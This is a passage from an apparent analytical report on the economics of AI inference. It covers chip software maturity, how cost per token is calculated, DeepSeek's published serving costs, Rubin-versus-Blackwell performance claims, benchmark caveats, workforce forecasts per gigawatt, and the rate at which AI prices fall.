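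DeepSeek also designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind. The successful first day is good evidence that Huawei's engineers can prepare a major model in time when its developer works with them. It is weaker evidence that they can do the same for models that other companies design for Nvidia's chips.

### What determines the size of the gain

Software usually improves fastest when a chip or a model is new, because engineers have not yet written the obvious kernels. A new model can therefore make an old chip perform badly again. Nvidia's Hopper chips ran DeepSeek R1 well for years, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that nobody has written the kernels Hopper needs for Kimi K3. Part of the performance gap between Hopper and newer chips on this model is due to that missing software.

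Popular models attract more of that work, but they can easily have dimensions that suit Ironwood poorly, which makes them harder to tune. The chip multiplies numbers in a grid of 256 by 256 units and fills unused places with zeros. If each attention head uses 128 numbers, the chip can use at most half the grid for attention, and with 64 numbers it can use at most a quarter. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model whose dimensions suit the chip takes weeks to tune, whereas one that doesn't may need new kernels before it can even match Nvidia's performance.

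Engineers also need chips to test their code on. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that AMD's developers lack stable groups of GPUs, especially for work that involves several servers. In July, AMD moved machines away from its vLLM team, which set back an effort to match the automatic tests that protect vLLM on Nvidia's chips. AMD planned to add about 8,000 GPUs for internal use during the year, but Shan and colleagues estimate that this would still leave it with less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable development capacity. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, uses different instructions from the MI355X, so AMD's engineers will have to write and test kernels for both.

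AI coding agents could shorten this work. Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD hardware, though getting software to run is much easier than making it fast. Wafer's *Performance per dollar is getting faster and cheaper* argues that agents are closing the software gap between AMD and Nvidia, but Wafer's business is optimising models and kernels. Every agent needs GPUs to test its code, so agents may worsen AMD's shortage before they relieve it.

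The gain from software can depend as much on the operating point as on any of these factors. One round of TPU tuning raised throughput by 9.2% with four simultaneous requests but lowered it by 5.3% with eight. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD comes closest to Nvidia at fast settings with small batches, because its kernels for spreading experts and users over many chips need more work. On GLM 5.3 with SGLang, AMD was far behind at 150 tokens per second per user in August but much closer at 50 in October, though newer software may explain some of that difference. AMD's software disadvantage measured at one speed can therefore overstate or understate its disadvantage at another.

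## Cost per token and how to read published claims about it

Because an operator pays for chips by the hour, better software lowers the cost of a token by fitting more tokens into each hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per chip × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip × share of capacity used)

Here, tokens per second per chip means the chip's full output at the chosen operating point. The table applies the formula to a chip that costs $2.31 an hour, at the slow and fast ends of the curve from Shan and colleagues.

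| Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per chip | Share of capacity used | Approximate cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5,900 | 100% | $0.11 |
| 25 | 5,900 | 40% | $0.27 |
| 260 | 200 | 100% | $3.20 |
| 260 | 200 | 40% | $8.00 |

The slow setting is realistic for a large service. CoreWeave reports a DeepSeek R1 system that handled 16,384 queries at once and produced 441,740 tokens per second, or about 27 per second for each query. Each chip produced 6,496 tokens per second, which would cost about $0.10 per million tokens at $2.31 per chip-hour. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, verified the system total but not the per-chip figure.

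### What the hourly cost includes

Total cost of ownership (TCO) includes the price of the chips and their share of the servers and network, plus interest, the data-centre building, cooling, electricity, repairs and staff. To get an hourly cost, analysts spread the purchase price over the hardware's expected life and add the running costs for each hour.

Suppose the hardware costs $45,000 per chip and lasts five years. That is 43,800 hours, so the purchase costs $1.03 an hour. If the chip needs 2.17 kilowatts, the allowance for a B200, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds only $0.17 an hour. If the hardware lasted four years instead of five, its cost would rise to $1.28 an hour, a larger increase than doubling the price of electricity would cause. Power matters a great deal to operators, mainly because a site's supply limits how many chips they can install.

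Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an operator that owns its hardware pays $1.84 an hour for a GB200, $2.36 for a GB300 and $3.57 for a Rubin chip. At those prices, a Rubin chip must produce 51% more tokens an hour than a GB300 to match its cost per token. The estimates come from a cost model that SemiAnalysis sells.

Rental prices are usually higher than the cost of owning a chip because they also cover the owner's profit and idle hours. Microsoft Azure, for example, has listed the much older H100 at $6.98 an hour, nearly twice the estimated cost of owning a Rubin chip. Cost per token can therefore differ severalfold depending on whether it is based on rent or ownership, even if the chips do the same work.

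### The cost of an underused server

Demand can change the cost even more. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) tested Mixtral 8x7B, an older MoE model with 46.7 billion parameters, on two H100 chips that together cost $13.96 an hour. The model had 16-bit weights and ran on vLLM. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens, and requests arrived at random times. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at an average of one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second, a 17.5-fold difference.

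The cost formula explains the higher figure. One request per second requires 256 output tokens per second, and dividing the hourly cost of $13.96 by an hour of that output gives about $15 per million tokens. The chips could have produced far more tokens if there had been more requests.

The lower figure, $0.87, is hard to reach in practice. It implies that the system produced about 4,500 output tokens and completed 17 requests per second, while 25 requests arrived per second. A queue would build up in continuous service. Patil set no limit on waiting times, so an operator that promised prompt replies would have to accept a lower load and a higher cost.

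Patil tested three models at two precisions each and found that cost per token was 17.5 to 36.3 times as high at the lowest load as at saturation. On older, cheaper A100 chips, it was 7.0 to 11.4 times as high. All the models were small by 2026 standards and the requests were short, so these ratios do not apply directly to a large service for agents. Low load still raises the cost per token of such a service, because a server with few requests can run only small batches.

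This helps large providers, whose demand is steadier because they combine requests from many customers. A company that runs its own server for a few employees may pay more per token than a provider would charge. At one request per second, Patil's Mixtral server cost more per token than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model. Most public cost calculators leave out this effect. Patil surveyed more than 15 of them and found that over 90% take only the model's name and the number of tokens as inputs.

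### Which tokens the figure counts

A cost "per million tokens" can refer to output tokens, all tokens, or output plus uncached input. For coding agents, the choice can change the figure several hundredfold. Suppose a request with the AgentX medians of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens uses one cent of chip time, and the server finds 95% of the input in its cache.

| Tokens counted | Number of tokens | Cost per million |
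|---|---|---|
| Output only | 444 | $22.52 |
| Output and uncached input | 7,544 | $1.33 |
| All input and output | 142,444 | $0.07 |

The request costs one cent in every row, so comparing a figure from the first row with one from the last would be meaningless.

An operator can also calculate a separate cost for each kind of token. With disaggregated serving, the cost per new input token is the cost of the prefill chips divided by the number of uncached input tokens, and the cost per output token is the cost of the decode chips divided by the number of output tokens. New input usually costs much less per token than output.

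Cached input costs even less, but the operator still pays to store and load it. When prefill and decode share chips, the operator has to choose how to divide the chips' cost between the two stages, and there is no single correct method.

Cost per output token also depends on the length of the reply. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured this for energy in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*. They ran a model with a billion parameters on an H200, in batches of 16 requests with about 4,000 input tokens each. Lengthening the replies from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per output token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, but raised the total energy for the batch from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules.

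These totals imply a fixed energy use of about 1.1 kilojoules, which includes prefill, plus about 9.4 joules for each decode step. A longer reply spreads the fixed energy over more tokens, so a model that writes long answers can look efficient per token even though each answer uses more energy and costs more.

### Cost and price

A provider's price has to cover idle capacity, free users, training, research and salaries as well as the chip time a customer uses, and it usually includes a profit. Suppose a million tokens cost $0.11 to generate on a fully used chip, but customers use only 40% of the capacity, which raises the cost to $0.27. If the provider wants 60% of its revenue left over for everything else, it has to charge $0.68, about six times the cost on a fully used chip.

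Lower costs don't necessarily lead to lower prices. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argue in *AI Value Capture* that agents have made tokens more valuable while software and hardware have made them much cheaper to produce. The difference between value and cost could go to users, AI companies, cloud companies, or the makers of chips and memory. Prices can therefore stay the same when costs fall a lot, or fall because of competition instead of better technology.

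Fast modes make the gap between cost and price harder to judge. Ibarra and colleagues describe 150 tokens per second per user as about 50% faster than the fast modes of leading models in July 2026, which implies that those modes ran at around 100 tokens per second. The premium for a fast mode depends on what customers will pay as well as on the extra chip time, so it does not reveal the provider's cost.

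Higher speeds are expensive even on new hardware. Running DeepSeek R1 on a Rubin rack at 350 tokens per second per user costs an estimated $4.18 per million output tokens. Output per megawatt is 36% higher at 300 tokens per second, which implies a cost of about $3.06. Both figures assume full use of the rack. If customers used only 30% of its capacity, the cost at 350 tokens per second would rise to about $14.

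### One day of DeepSeek's service

AI companies rarely publish both their token counts and their costs. DeepSeek did so in March 2025 for a 24-hour period in late February, when it was serving its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800 chips. It calculated what it would have earned if every token had sold at the full price of R1:

| Kind of token | Number | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
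| Input found in the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |

The total was about $562,000. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

The theoretical profit was therefore 545% of the cost, or about 85% of revenue.

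The real profit was much lower. DeepSeek explained that it charged much less for V3 than for R1, offered its website and app for free, and gave discounts at quiet times of day. It did not publish its actual revenue. If customers had paid for half of the tokens, at half the R1 price on average, revenue would have been about $140,500 and the profit about 38% of revenue.

The calculation also uses a favorable estimate of costs. It counts only the average number of servers in use by the service, but DeepSeek used up to 278 at peak times and moved some of them to research and training at night. If the company had no other work for the spare servers, the service would have to pay for all 278 around the clock, raising the cost by 23% to about $106,800. The calculation also leaves out salaries and the cost of training the models.

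DeepSeek's throughput figures allow separate estimates of input and output costs. A prefill server processed an average of 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, and a decode server produced an average of 14,800 output tokens per second. At $16 per server-hour, input cost about $0.06 per million tokens and output about $0.30. Multiplying these rates by the token counts gives almost exactly the reported total of $87,072, so the figures are consistent, although they all come from the company. That total works out to $0.11 per million tokens across all 776 billion input and output tokens, or $0.52 per million output tokens if input is not counted.

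These low costs also depended on slow replies. Each user received only 20 to 22 tokens per second, which allowed large batches.

### Vera Rubin against Blackwell

Published comparisons put the advantage of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks over its Blackwell racks at anywhere from 39% to 67-fold. The table lists the main claims from 2026.

| Month | Rubin's advantage | Older system | Tokens per second per user | Test |
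|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 10 times per megawatt | GB200, 2025 software | about 150 | DeepSeek R1 |
| July | about 2 times per megawatt | GB300 | up to 100 | DeepSeek R1 |
| July | about 4 times per megawatt | GB300 | about 200 | DeepSeek R1 |
| July | 5.4 times per megawatt | GB300 | 300 | DeepSeek R1 |
| August | up to 30 times per megawatt | GB300 | 160 | AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| September | up to 67 times per dollar | GB300 | 170 | AgentX |
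| September | 39% more revenue per gigawatt | strongest GB300 set-up | – | AgentX |
| November | 11 times per kilowatt | GB300 | at least 50 over the whole request | MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 |

In March 2026, NVIDIA claimed that Vera Rubin had up to 10 times Blackwell's inference performance per watt and a tenth of its cost per token. According to Futurum's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results*, the tenfold figure came from internal modelling, and no one outside the company had measured it yet. In July, CoreWeave measured a tenfold gain per megawatt on an early Rubin rack.

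CoreWeave's announcement does not give a date for the Blackwell results it used. Ibarra and colleagues identify them as results from 2025, so the comparison leaves out a year of software improvements on the older rack. The comparison also uses the speed at which the gap was widest. Against the same baseline, Rubin's advantage was less than threefold at low speeds and about sixfold at 200 tokens per second per user.

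Ibarra and colleagues made a fairer comparison between CoreWeave's Rubin results and their own Blackwell results from July 2026. Both sets of results count only output tokens and include the power of all the chips, including those doing prefill. On this basis, Rubin's advantage over GB300 was about twofold up to 100 tokens per second per user and about fourfold near 200.

The article's introduction presents the 5.4-fold figure as an advantage over GB200, but this appears to be a mistake. The main text gives it as Rubin's advantage over GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user. GB200 cannot reach that speed, so there is no GB200 result to compare with. For GB300, 300 is the highest usable speed. Rubin produces about 96,400 tokens per second per megawatt at that speed, so a 5.4-fold advantage implies about 17,900 for GB300.

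The size of the advantage also depends on the unit. At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin produces 5.4 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 and about 5 times as many per dollar. Since a Rubin chip costs 51% more per hour, it must produce about 7.6 times as many tokens per hour as a GB300 chip.

The July comparison may understate what Rubin can do for agents. CoreWeave used an engineering sample with early software, and its unverified test had short inputs. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's larger and faster memory to help more with very large models and long contexts.

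Nvidia's own tests on AgentX gave Rubin a much larger advantage. Nvidia reports up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt, and *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a cost per token up to 35 times lower. As of August, SemiAnalysis had not reviewed these results. Rubin's advantage was smaller per dollar than per megawatt in the July estimates, but in Nvidia's results it is larger per dollar. The two maximums may come from different speeds, or Nvidia may have used different cost assumptions.

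Asianet Newsable reports an even larger ratio from SemiAnalysis's September AgentX analysis: at 170 tokens per second, Rubin had up to 67 times the total throughput of GB300 per dollar of ownership cost. If the July cost estimates still applied, each Rubin chip would have produced about 100 times as many tokens as a GB300 chip. A ratio that large suggests that GB300 was close to its maximum speed, where its total throughput falls almost to nothing.

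Any sensible operator would instead run GB300 at a slower setting that earns more. The same analysis estimates that Rubin brings in only 39% more revenue and 42% more profit per gigawatt than the strongest GB300 set-up. Asianet Newsable also mentions "more than twice the profit per gigawatt" without explaining how this fits with the 42%. The larger figure may come from a comparison with a weaker GB300 set-up.

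An operator deciding whether to replace GB300 racks for an ordinary service should therefore look at the 39% figure or the twofold advantage at moderate speeds. The 67-fold figure matters to an operator that has already promised its customers 170 tokens per second, because GB300 is barely viable at that speed.

Results from MLPerf Inference, an older benchmark from MLCommons, are closer to the lower figures. electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026) reports that Rubin reached up to 2.5 times GB300's throughput on DeepSeek R1 in Nvidia's preview results from September, and up to 3.7 times on a model that processes images and text. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* lists a Rubin chip at 2,300 watts and GB300 at 1,400. If the ratios are per chip, Rubin's throughput per watt of chip power is only about 1.5 to 2.3 times GB300's.

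The November result comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test that sends requests to a running service. NVIDIA (2026) compared the two systems on agent work with Kimi K3:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous queries | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second for the system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user, including the initial wait | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power | 100.9 kilowatts | 60 kilowatts |

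Rubin's advantage was about 11-fold per kilowatt and 28-fold per chip. The GB300 system was handling one query per chip, so it was also working in very small batches. The benchmark does not estimate performance between measured points (MLCommons, 2026). The GB300 run was faster than the required 50 tokens per second, so a run with a few more users might have still met that requirement with higher throughput.

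The power figures are also hard to reconcile. They work out to 1.25 kilowatts per GB300 chip, which is less than Hardwareluxx's rating for the chip alone, and 3.15 kilowatts per Rubin chip, which is well above that chip's rating. If the GB300 figure leaves out some equipment, Rubin's real advantage per kilowatt is even larger. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not the Rubin one.

Claims also become vaguer as people repeat them. In Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Logs Best Day In Over A Month*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claims 30 times Blackwell's performance in processing language models, with no speed or workload attached. The number 35 has at least three meanings:

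- In February 2026, IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reported a cost per token up to 35 times lower for GB300 than for Nvidia's Hopper chips.
- Tech Jacks Solutions reports an unverified Nvidia claim of 35 times the throughput per megawatt for Rubin over GB200.
- Nvidia's August claim is about the cost per token of Rubin compared with GB300.

The first and last figures can't be multiplied to conclude that tokens cost 1,225 times less on Rubin than on Hopper, because each is a maximum for a particular speed and workload. IT-Online's article also reports that GB300 was at most 1.5 times cheaper than GB200 on long inputs. That difference is much smaller, but it is between two systems that operators might actually be choosing from.

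### A checklist for published figures

A reader needs eight details to judge a claim about cost or throughput. The table gives them for three benchmarks.

| Detail | InferenceX, including AgentX | MLPerf Inference | AA-AgentPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Several recent open models | A fixed set, including DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Precision | Varies by result | Submitter's choice, with a minimum accuracy | The model's released weights have 4-bit experts |
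| Workload | Recorded coding sessions, or fixed lengths in older tests | Standard datasets | Coding agents with simulated tool calls |
| Speed | A curve from slow to fast | Fixed scenarios | Minimum speeds and maximum waits |
| Baseline date | New runs when settings change | Numbered rounds | First results in 2026 |
| Tokens counted | Input, output or both | Output | None, because it counts agents |
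| Power counted | SemiAnalysis' estimate of provisioned power | Optional measurement | Agents per megawatt |
| Who measured | SemiAnalysis, with help from vendors | Companies, with review by MLCommons | Artificial Analysis |

MLPerf Inference has the strictest quality check of the three but gives only a few points on the curve. A system running DeepSeek R1 must reach 99% of the 16-bit model's accuracy, according to NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*. The AgentX replay doesn't measure quality. MLPerf's interactive scenario for DeepSeek R1 requires five times the token rate of the ordinary server scenario, according to NVIDIA, so results from the two are not comparable. MLCommons (2026) also allows speculative decoding in the interactive scenario.

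Published results rarely include measured power. For the September 2025 round of MLPerf Inference, insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports two submissions with power measurements, only one of them for a data centre. Most figures per megawatt are therefore based on rated or estimated power. Koparkar describes power-management software that could let the same power supply support up to 40% more chips, so a comparison that applied it to only one system would be unfair.

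AA-AgentPerf counts how many agents a system can serve within set limits on speed and waiting time, which is close to what an operator sells. Its contexts are much shorter than those in AgentX, but the two benchmarks give similar results when comparing GB300 with the older H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. TechDefused reports that GB300 served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on AA-AgentPerf, and Nvidia reports up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt on AgentX. For Kimi K3, Nvidia's figure is about 80 times, partly because of the missing Hopper kernels.

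The number of chips also matters, because MLPerf results often give the output of a whole system. Nvidia's results page lists 2.49 million tokens per second for DeepSeek R1 on 288 GB300 chips and 58,582 on eight B200s. The GB300 system's total is 43 times as high, but its output per chip is only 18% higher. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to state such differences and forbid comparisons between MLPerf results and those of other benchmarks.

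Simple arithmetic can catch other errors. The headline of *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives Rubin 800,000 tokens per second and GB200 80,000 "at The Same 150MW". By SemiAnalysis' figures, 150 megawatts of Rubin racks would produce over 14 million tokens per second even at 300 tokens per second per user. The 150 is almost certainly tokens per second per user, and the totals are probably per megawatt.

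## Forecasting how much AI work the installed chips can do

Companies announce data centres in gigawatts, but forecasters usually want to know how many AI systems those data centres could run at once. The basic conversion is short:

simultaneous streams = megawatts × output tokens per second per megawatt ÷ tokens per second per stream

A stream is one reply in progress. The number of megawatts is often public, but the other two numbers depend on the model, the software and the operating point, so estimates for the same site can differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

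### One gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks

Ibarra and colleagues give Rubin's output on DeepSeek R1 as 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt when each user receives 300 tokens per second. One gigawatt of utility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, could therefore support:

1,000 × 96,446 ÷ 300 ≈ 321,000 streams

The cost estimates in the same article imply about 298,000 Rubin chips per gigawatt, so each chip serves roughly one stream. A stream costs about $3.30 an hour if the site is always full. The performance data come from CoreWeave's unverified early test, and the calculation assumes that thousands of racks would perform as well as one.

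The table repeats the calculation for other conditions. The Kimi K3 rows scale up the MLPerf Endpoints results. The Kimi K2.6 rows use Epoch AI's model of 3.46 million Blackwell chips. Those chips would need about 7.5 gigawatts at 2.17 kilowatts each, the allowance for a B200.

| Chips and model | Workload | Tokens per second per stream | Streams per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, DeepSeek R1 | 8,000 input, 1,000 output tokens | 300 | 60,000 |
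| Rubin, DeepSeek R1 | 8,000 input, 1,000 output tokens | 350 | 202,000 |
| Rubin, DeepSeek R1 | 8,000 input, 1,000 output tokens | 300 | 321,000 |
| GB300, Kimi K3 | Agents | 56 | 800,000 |
| GB200 and GB300, Kimi K2.6 (modelled) | 128,000 input, 1,000 output tokens | 35 | 1.9 million |
| Rubin, Kimi K3 | Agents | 50 | 10 million |
| GB200 and GB300, Kimi K2.6 (modelled) | 8,000 input, 1,000 output tokens | 35 | 76 million |

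The Kimi K3 results probably leave out some of the power a whole site needs, so the figures in those rows may be too high. The bottom row is a calculation for short requests and slow replies, with every rack full.

All these figures also assume that customers use the full capacity. If they use 40% on average, the 321,000 streams become 128,000. For agents running a large recent model at around 50 tokens per second, a gigawatt would support between 0.8 and 10 million streams at full load, or 0.3 to 4 million at 40%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the chips, the speed and the workload.

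### From streams to workers

A stream can run for all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. If a stream produced as much per hour as a person, 321,000 streams would do as much work as about 1.35 million full-time employees. Very little evidence supports that assumption, especially for DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025.

Another method divides the site's daily token output by the number of tokens a person already uses each day. At 300 tokens per second per stream, the one-gigawatt site produces 8.3 trillion output tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Meta's employees each use about 1 million output tokens a day, and that the $300 a day some Apple engineers are allowed to spend would buy about 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7. The site could supply 8.3 million people at Meta's rate or 1.7 million at Apple's limit. These people still do their jobs,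 so this method estimates how many employees the AI could assist, not how many it could replace.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a digital employee as one that takes a rough request, plans the work, solves problems or asks for help, and continues until the work is finished. Converting token output into a number of workers therefore requires assumptions about how many tokens a job takes, how often the result is right and how much human checking it needs. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per finished task on average, so the same chips support half as many workers as they would if it always succeeded.

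There must also be enough work that many agents can do in parallel. An October 2026 article from Epoch AI argues that the planned chips could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asks whether there is enough work for them. Research is hard to split among agents because some experiments must wait for earlier results. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that such limits could slow progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

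A forecast of how many AI researchers could run should count only the chips that owners would make available for research. Some forecasts assume that a company will train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on the same chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* disputes this, partly because cloud companies would use most of their chips to serve customers.

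### How fast prices have fallen

Many forecasters use prices instead, because a falling price for the same quality suggests that each dollar buys more AI work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found much slower price declines than a widely used 2025 estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI. A 2026 Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman gives a rate between the two.

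| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Cheapest price per token at a fixed score | About three years to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold, median about 50-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to complete tasks at a fixed level | Since 2023 | About 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
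| Zhu | List price per token across the market at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7-fold |

Cottier and colleagues pick a score that an older model reached, find the cheapest model that matches it at each later date, and fit an exponential trend to the prices. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model beat that score for $0.12 per million tokens. Between those two points, the price fell about 27-fold a year, while the fitted trend falls 40-fold a year.

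The fastest price declines were measured over short periods. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. Extending the fitted trend to a full year gives a nearly 900-fold decline, although nobody observed a fall that large. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines are recent and may not last.

Gundlach and colleagues multiply the price per token by the number of tokens each model used on the benchmark. This matters for reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer. A model that charges a tenth as much per token but uses four times as many tokens is only 2.5 times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues then fit this equation to models that offered the best score for their cost when they appeared:

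log(cost of the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + *c* × time in years

The coefficient *c* measures how the cost of reaching the same score changes each year. Its estimated values imply that this cost falls 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (AIME) and 4.7-fold on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. The coding estimate is so uncertain that the data are compatible with no fall. Besides the token counts, Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower rates to a later starting date and almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

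On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching scores in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold in the lowest band. A single rate of price decline for all AI work therefore hides large differences.

Zhu estimates a hedonic index, which measures how list prices change when quality stays constant. The quality measure combines results from 64 benchmarks. The price of a given model falls only 7% a year on average, because companies rarely cut the prices of existing models. The hedonic index falls about 40% a year because new models offer more capability at similar prices.

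The index covers the whole market, including models that a cost-conscious buyer would ignore, while the other studies in the table follow the cheapest or most cost-effective models. The measured decline also depends on which models are included and how they are weighted. In a subset of 56 models with usage data for 2025, prices fell about 7-fold a year, or 21-fold when Zhu weighted each model by its use. Half of the main index's decline occurred in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

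### The price of a completed task

A customer who wants a finished piece of work cares about the price per task, which also depends on how many tokens the model needs. Zhu's estimates of this price change direction with the period and the statistical window:

| Period | Estimated annual change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
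| March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Every interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with either a rise or a fall. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result in an earlier version for this reason. The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply that count to all earlier months.

These results do not refute Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold estimate, because Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some level of performance in their study. Still, a forecaster who uses the 13-fold rate is relying on one research group's method without an independent check.

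### What a price fall contains

A lower price can come from better chips, better serving software, better models or thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues separate some of these by comparing all models with open-weight models, which anyone can run. Competition should keep the price of open models close to their cost, so they treat the extra price decline among all models as a sign of shrinking margins. For hardware, they assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, so the same money buys 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as much computing each year.

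| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Shrinking margins | 1.15 | 2.49 |
| Everything else | 3.22 | 3.28 |
| Total (product of the three) | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Gundlach and colleagues call the last factor algorithmic progress. It includes better serving software, better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. If serving software contributed a factor of 1.4 a year, the low-speed gain on GB200 racks, better models would account for the remaining factor of 2.3.

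The threefold figure is uncertain. It applies only to open models that offered the best score for their cost. Across all open models, the GPQA Diamond factor is 0.85, which means no measurable progress. The hardware factor is an average for the chip market, so if faster memory and links make new chips improve inference by more than 43% a year, some of the hardware gain is counted as algorithmic progress.

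When a provider accepts a lower profit margin, customers can afford more tokens, but this doesn't increase how many tokens its chips can produce. The investment firm a16z noted in 2024 that competition among companies hosting the same open models had pushed down margins and prices.

### Counting the same gain twice

A forecaster can estimate the number of completed tasks from money or from hardware:

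tasks = spending ÷ price per task

tasks = chips × tokens per chip ÷ tokens per task

The price in the first formula already reflects better chips and software. Mixing the two formulas counts those gains twice.

Suppose a forecaster takes Epoch AI's estimate that the computing capacity for inference grows 3.4-fold a year and multiplies it by the 5.3-fold fall in the price of a GPQA Diamond score. The result is growth of 18-fold a year. But the 3.4 already includes better chips, and thinner margins add no capacity. Only the factor of 3.22 for algorithmic progress should remain:

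3.4 × 3.22 ≈ 10.9-fold a year

The first forecast is 1.65 times too high after one year and 4.5 times too high after three. With the AIME figures, where margins shrank more, it is 45 times too high after three years. Even the corrected calculation assumes that users keep asking for the same quality of work. If they move to larger models, part of the gain goes into better answers.

Forecasts can also count software gains twice. At low speeds, Rubin has a cost advantage of just over twofold against GB200 racks running 2025 software, which already includes a gain of about 1.4-fold from newer software. Multiplying that advantage by a separate software trend would count the gain again and give almost threefold.

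### Does the cost of inference limit deployment?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI agents become expensive when they work near the limit of their ability. His figures, as quoted by a Hacker News commenter, divide an agent's cost by the hours a human would need for the same task. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's older o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of 1.5 hours, more than a human would. GPT-5 at two hours and o3 at 1.5 hours each fail half the time. A two-hour task therefore costs GPT-5's user $240 per attempt and an average of $480 per success, excluding the cost of spotting failures.

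Ord also argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, helps largely by teaching them to make use of longer outputs. A company pays for training once but pays for the longer outputs every time a customer uses the model. Costs would then keep rising as agents take on harder work.

In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often require more steps, and that when a model can already solve a task with enough computing, using more computing for inference is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. It disagrees with Ord about how long the burden lasts, noting that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

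gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a secondary summary of Epoch AI's evidence, gives an example. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million. That is an 8.6-fold reduction in tokens in eight months, although the saving in money would be smaller if the newer model charged more per token.

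Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a stronger objection. It finds that current frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks they complete successfully half the time, and that this ratio has not risen as models improved. Total cost per task has risen because the tasks are longer. For a human paid $100 an hour, 3% is $3, far below Ord's $120. The two analyses cover different models, and Ord's high figures are for models working near the limit of their ability, where a small gain in ability costs a lot. His figures for Grok 4 range from $0.40 an hour at its most efficient task length to $13 near its limit.

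Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching an earlier score falls. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress is associated with higher spending. If the price of a given result fell 5.3-fold a year, Ord's $480 task would cost about $91 after one year and $17 after two. At the 1.7-fold rate for the lowest scores, it would cost $166 after two years. The evidence therefore suggests a delay between when an agent can first do a task and when it can do it cheaply, but the length of that delay depends on which rate applies.

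### A possible compute crunch

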